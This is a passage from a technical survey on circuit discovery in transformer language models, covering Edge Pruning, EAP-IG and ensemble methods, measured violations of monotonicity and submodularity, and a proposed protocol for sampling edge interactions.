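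The sizes differ so much because the standard model's curve is nearly flat after 1,000 edges. Its faithfulness is 0.87 at 1,000 edges and only 0.91 at 8,000. The adversarially trained model scores 0.91 at 1,000. The 0.04 gap in faithfulness at 1,000 edges therefore produces a fourfold difference in size when the target is 90% and none when it is 85%.

The results at high targets are consistent across models. All four adversarially trained models that met Elimadi's robustness criteria needed at most 2,000 edges to reach either 90% or 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the adversarially trained model again needed fewer edges, with 1,000 against 4,000 at 90% and 2,000 against 8,000 at 95%. The reversal at 70% is less reliable because it is one step on the list of sizes, and in the second pair the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit at 70% too. Elimadi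 does not count circuits below 85% as faithful, although *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* accepted 80%.

Binary search could have changed the comparison at the 95% threshold. The adversarially trained model scores 0.97 with 2,000 edges, 0.92 with 4,000 and 0.98 with 8,000. On Elimadi's 16 sizes, a binary search that rounds its midpoint down returns 2,000, but one that rounds up tests 4,000, which is below the threshold, and returns 8,000. The standard model's result is 16,000 either way, so rounding up instead of down would reduce the difference between the models from eightfold to twofold.

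Binary search can also return a passing size when a smaller circuit passes and a larger one fails. On the year task with a 90% target, the standard model's circuits pass at 256 edges, fail at 512, pass at 1,000 and 2,000, and fail again at 4,000. A binary search that rounds down returns 1,000.

The full scan can also miss a crossing. Elimadi's scan first meets the target at 4,000 edges, which Elimadi takes to mean that the true crossing lies between 2,000 and 4,000. But the curve could have risen above the target and fallen back between two smaller tested sizes, and only monotonicity or a finer scan could rule that out.

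## How large the violations are in practice

Series paths, backup heads and negative name movers remove the standard guarantees, but a search can still find good circuits. If interactions between edges hurt the search in real models, methods that consider edges jointly should find better circuits than methods that score each edge alone. Researchers can also measure gains and interactions directly, but so far they have mostly done so for attention heads.

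### Optimising all edges together

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a mask with a value from 0 (ablated) to 1 (included). Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to bring the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of active edges down to a target. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Each mask's gradient depends on the current values of the others, so the method can drop an edge once a duplicate is in the circuit.

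The table compares circuits with 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges (about 1,100) on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. It lists each circuit's KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better. Guessing between the two names at random would give about 0.69.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples | Time, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 | 21 s |
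| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | not run | 18,783 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2,756 s |

EAP's poor result could come from its gradient estimates, though using more data did not improve the result. ACDC is the more informative comparison because it measures the effect of each deletion exactly, but it tests edges one at a time and does not revisit earlier choices. Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of one of ACDC's circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges. The methods' results were much closer on IOI with a single template and on choosing "he" or "she" for a name. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time methods are good enough for such simple tasks.

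For every edge in four circuits, they also compared the KL divergence after removing the edge from the circuit with the KL divergence after removing it from the full model. Edges that mattered in the model always mattered in the circuit. But some edges that made no difference in the model had a small effect in the circuit, probably because the circuit lacked the edges that back them up. These edges contribute less as the circuit grows, which contradicts additivity but is what submodularity predicts. The comparison could easily miss edges that contribute more as the circuit grows, since Edge Pruning tends to drop an edge that is useless without a missing partner.

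A larger experiment came close to a direct test of submodularity. Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They found circuit A with prompts that gave an instruction and circuit B with prompts that gave solved examples. They then tested each circuit, and the set of edges they share, on both kinds of prompt.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, solved examples |
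|---|---|---|---|
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |
| A | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| B | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |

Accuracy rises every time a circuit is replaced by a larger one that contains it, so these circuits show no violation of monotonicity. *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) lists an equivalent condition for submodularity, which is that the scores of two overlapping sets must add up to at least the score of their union plus the score of their intersection. Under this condition, the union of these circuits, which has 1,852 edges, could score at most 82.5% with the instruction and 93.5% with solved examples. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report the union's accuracy, which is needed to complete the test.

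### Masks and ensembles on the MIB benchmark

Later work on mask optimisation shows smaller gains. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores and refined the masks for 1,000 steps. They also averaged the scores of three attribution methods, then averaged all four sets of scores. The table gives results on the benchmark's private test sets.

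| Method | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 MCQA | Mean CPR | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Edge Pruning from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Mean of three attribution scores | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Mean of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Joint optimisation raised CPR substantially only for GPT-2. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the whole improvement came from averaging three sets of one-at-a-time scores, and joint optimisation added nothing. This suggests that the problem there was noisy scores rather than interactions. The comparison also favours Edge Pruning, because the team tuned its settings on the validation sets to maximise CPR minus CMD. Since these CPR values are above 1, the gains mean that the circuits outperform the model by more, not that they resemble it more closely. CMD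 was already close to 0, so it had little room to improve.

Scoring whole paths is another way to account for edges that work together, but its results were uneven. Arad and colleagues report that the path method of Brunello and colleagues had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG had 0.02.

A joint method can also perform worse than separate scores because its search is harder. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, note that mask learning optimises faithfulness directly but is non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. From 12 random starting points, Edge Pruning found circuits of similar size and faithfulness, but any two typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. Similar performance from the joint method and EAP-IG therefore does not show that interactions between edges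 are small.

### Circuits for a single question

Averaging edge scores over many prompts can hide how an edge behaves on any one of them. Wu and Barez looked for "query circuits", which explain a model's answer to a single question. Their prompts came from IOI, arithmetic, the harder set of school science questions and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. For everything except IOI, their main model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. They ranked the edges by EAP-IG score on one question and kept the top n, so the larger circuits contained the smaller ones.

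As the number of edges n grew, faithfulness f sometimes fell below 0 and sometimes rose above 1. On one marketing question, the full model's margin for the right answer was 0.96 with the original question and 0.53 with the corrupted one. A circuit of 5,000 edges had a margin of −0.13, which gave an f of −1.57. The average f over all 152 astronomy questions still fluctuated widely as n grew, whereas the average on IOI mostly stayed between 0 and 1.

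Faithfulness measured on a single question has no sampling error, so any real drop as edges are added refutes monotonicity for that question. The size of the changes is less meaningful because many of these questions have a small gap between the intact and corrupted margins.

For this reason, Wu and Barez replaced f with normalized deviation faithfulness, the distance score that cannot fall below 0. This prevents any single question from dominating an average, but it also hides how badly a circuit fails, since f values of 2.15 and −1.57 both become 0. Random circuits average between 0.1 and 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so a score of 0 there is below chance.

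By this score, EAP-IG, which ranks edges by scoring each one separately, needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the network, to do better than random selection on the astronomy questions. Using up to 1,000 integration steps did not help, so the error is not in how the method averages gradients. Wu and Barez attribute the error to noise in the gradients and to "combinatorial effects among edges" that separate scores do not capture.

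Their remedy, best-of-N sampling, keeps the separate scores but tests whole circuits:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Compute EAP-IG scores separately on the question and on each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the required size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest bounded score.

The best circuit with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the network) scored about 0.6 on average across MMLU. Plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges to match that. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a circuit with 5,000 edges (0.3% of the network) scored 0.4, and EAP-IG did not reach that score with 300,000 edges.

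Small faithful circuits therefore exist where one-at-a-time ranking misses them. Random noise in the scores does not seem to be the only reason, since averaging the ten sets of scores did not help. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging can lower the ranking of edges that matter only for the original wording. In another variant, they replaced 10% or 30% of a circuit's edges at random, nine times over, and kept the best result. This also found some small, faithful circuits, so exchanging a few edges can greatly affect faithfulness even when the overall ranking is sensible.

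Part of the improvement must come from luck, because the method selects and tests each circuit on the same question. If each circuit had a 10% chance of matching the model by coincidence, at least one of ten would match 65% of the time. As a partial control, the best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. The selected circuits also share more edges than they would by chance. For one IOI sentence, seven circuits of 500 edges had 66 edges in common, while two random circuits of that size would share about eight.

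A stronger check would run the chosen circuits on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) did this for circuits from several discovery methods and found that the worse of two circuits sometimes has higher faithfulness, even when both have the same size and come from the same method. In one setting, choosing the more faithful circuit in these misranked pairs lowered performance on held-out prompts by 11.75 percentage points.

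### Removing edges from published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether published circuits contain unnecessary edges. They removed each edge in turn and recorded how much the circuit's output changed. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the newly added edges. They counted an original edge as unnecessary if removing it did not reliably change the output more than removing most of these randomly added edges did.

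The circuits for IOI and the year task both failed the test. The team then removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They report in the introduction that removing 20% of the edges from two circuits had little impact, but in the detailed results they give figures of about 20% for IOI and about 50% for the year task.

These results are mild evidence for additivity among weak edges. If many of the removed edges had been backups for one another, each would have seemed unnecessary on its own, but removing them together would have done damage. But the circuits are not additive throughout. For IOI, removing more edges sometimes brought the score closer to the full model's, which the team attributes to mechanisms such as the negative name movers. Since these circuits are nested, closeness to the full model is not monotone in this case.

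Random circuits show much stronger dependence between edges. Both published circuits, which keep only a small part of the network, were more faithful than most random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, as one would expect if many edges are useless without others.

### Interactions measured on heads

Shi and colleagues also found that ablating the circuit alone did more damage than ablating the whole model, but only with corrupted-input ablation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured this effect for the 26 IOI heads and the other 118 heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The last column of the table below converts the drops to f, with heads as the units.

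| Heads left intact | Drop in logit difference | f |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 0 | 1 |
| The 26 circuit heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 | 0.61 |
| The other 118 | 4.75 ± 0.14 | −0.29 |
| None | 3.68 ± 0.15 | 0 |

Adding the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit to the empty circuit lowers f by 0.29, so f is not monotone. f falls on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Adding the same heads to the 26-head circuit raises f by 0.39. The interaction between the two groups is therefore +0.68, a violation of submodularity about two-thirds the size of the full model's score.

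Individual pairs interact less. In the same paper, the researchers tested 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of the heads it relies on. All 36 had a positive interaction in f, and no 95% confidence interval included 0. The largest interaction was about 0.14. Pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover interacted negatively. The researchers chose the pairs by function and tested them only in the otherwise intact model, so these results can't be used to estimate how often a random pair would violate submodularity.

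Redundancy produces interactions of similar importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found a gap of 0.63 between the joint and separate effects of the name movers and their backups, about a quarter of the model's intact margin of 2.57. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, found that ablating ten heads together had a nearly additive effect on one kind of sycophancy, at 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects, but 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum on two other kinds in the same model.

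Compiled models would understate the size of the violations. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examined 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, and in 99 of them no component interacted measurably with the rest of the network.

### A protocol for edges

No published study appears to report how often random edges in a language model violate monotonicity or submodularity, with confidence intervals. The measurement is feasible:

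1. Fix the model, the ablation, the metric and a set of prompts, and compute m(N) − m(∅).
2. Draw base circuits S from several sources, such as the nested circuits of a ranking, the circuits a search visits, and the full model with some edges removed. Uniformly random circuits are less useful because most of them recover almost nothing.
3. For each S, draw two edges i and j outside it. Run S, S + i, S + j and S + i + j on the same prompts. These runs give four marginal gains and one interaction.
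4. Compute a confidence interval for each value from the prompt-by-prompt differences. Count a violation only if the whole interval lies on the wrong side of 0.
5. Report the rate and typical size of violations for each source of base circuits. Compute the interval for the rate by resampling whole base circuits, since pairs tested on the same circuit are not independent.

Some pairs should be edges in series or into the same node, with their results reported separately. Most random edges will have tiny effects, since the average gain per edge in GPT-2 small is 1/32,491 of the full score. Adding edges in blocks of a few hundred would produce effects large enough to measure.

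The same runs give an upper limit on the submodularity ratio γ. γ is the minimum ratio of separate to joint gains, so it cannot exceed the ratio for any sampled set of edges with a positive joint gain. The lowest of many noisy estimates will tend to be too low, so one should measure that ratio again on new prompts.

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the fully ablated model 0.5. Runs on 100 prompts for one pair of important edges give these averages:

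| Circuit | Logit difference | f |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| S + i | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| S + j | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| S + i + j | 2.15 | 0.55 |

Adding edge i to S changes faithfulness by −0.02, but by +0.20 once edge j is present. If the effect of adding i to S has a standard deviation of 0.45 logits across prompts, the 95% interval for the first change is −0.05 to +0.01, which includes zero and so does not count as a violation of monotonicity. With 400 prompts and the same average, the interval would be about −0.035 to −0.005, which does count.

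The interaction is 0.55 − 0.28 − 0.35 + 0.30 = +0.22. With a standard deviation of 0.9 logits, its interval on 100 prompts is 0.16 to 0.28, which clearly violates submodularity. The separate gains at S add up to 0.03 and the joint gain is 0.25, so γ is at most about 0.12. Even if f were monotone, the standard bound could guarantee greedy selection no more than about 11% of the best score.

If 60 of 500 independently drawn pairs had intervals entirely above 0, the estimated rate would be 12%, with an interval of about 9% to 15%. About 12 of the 500 would look like violations by chance if every true interaction were 0. The experiment would take 2,000 circuit evaluations, or about half an hour at one second each.

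### What sampling cannot certify

Sampling can refute monotonicity or submodularity but cannot prove either. If 3,000 random draws contained no violation, we could be 95% confident that the violation rate was below about 0.1%. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so a rate of 0.1% would still allow about half a million violations for a single base circuit. A search also does not visit circuits at random, and it may favour the edges that interact most.

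The same limitation applies to γ. *KITE* (2025), which chooses examples to include in a language model's prompt, estimated the ratio from random sets, found a minimum of 0.395, and concluded that greedy selection is still guaranteed about 33% of the best score. But *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) defines the ratio as a minimum over every allowed set, so the sampled minimum is only an upper bound. An unsampled set could make γ much lower, so sampling can't provide the lower bound that a guarantee needs.

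Checking only the circuits along a search has a similar weakness. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) obtained a ratio of 1 this way on its main selection problem, but notes that this result is necessary for submodularity and does not prove it. On the paper's second problem, involving sets of rubric criteria, the ratios were between 0.13 and 0.41.

*Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (2022) derives lower bounds on γ for removing neurons from a network when the remaining weights can adjust. Computing these bounds exactly is NP-hard, so the paper also gives a looser bound that is easy to compute. Neither applies to circuits, because circuits keep their original weights.

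Researchers can test every combination of a few components. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 circuits that can be formed from ten heads, and found that three heads had almost no effect alone but interacted strongly with others. Each additional head doubles the number of circuits, so testing all combinations of the 26 IOI heads would require about 67 million.
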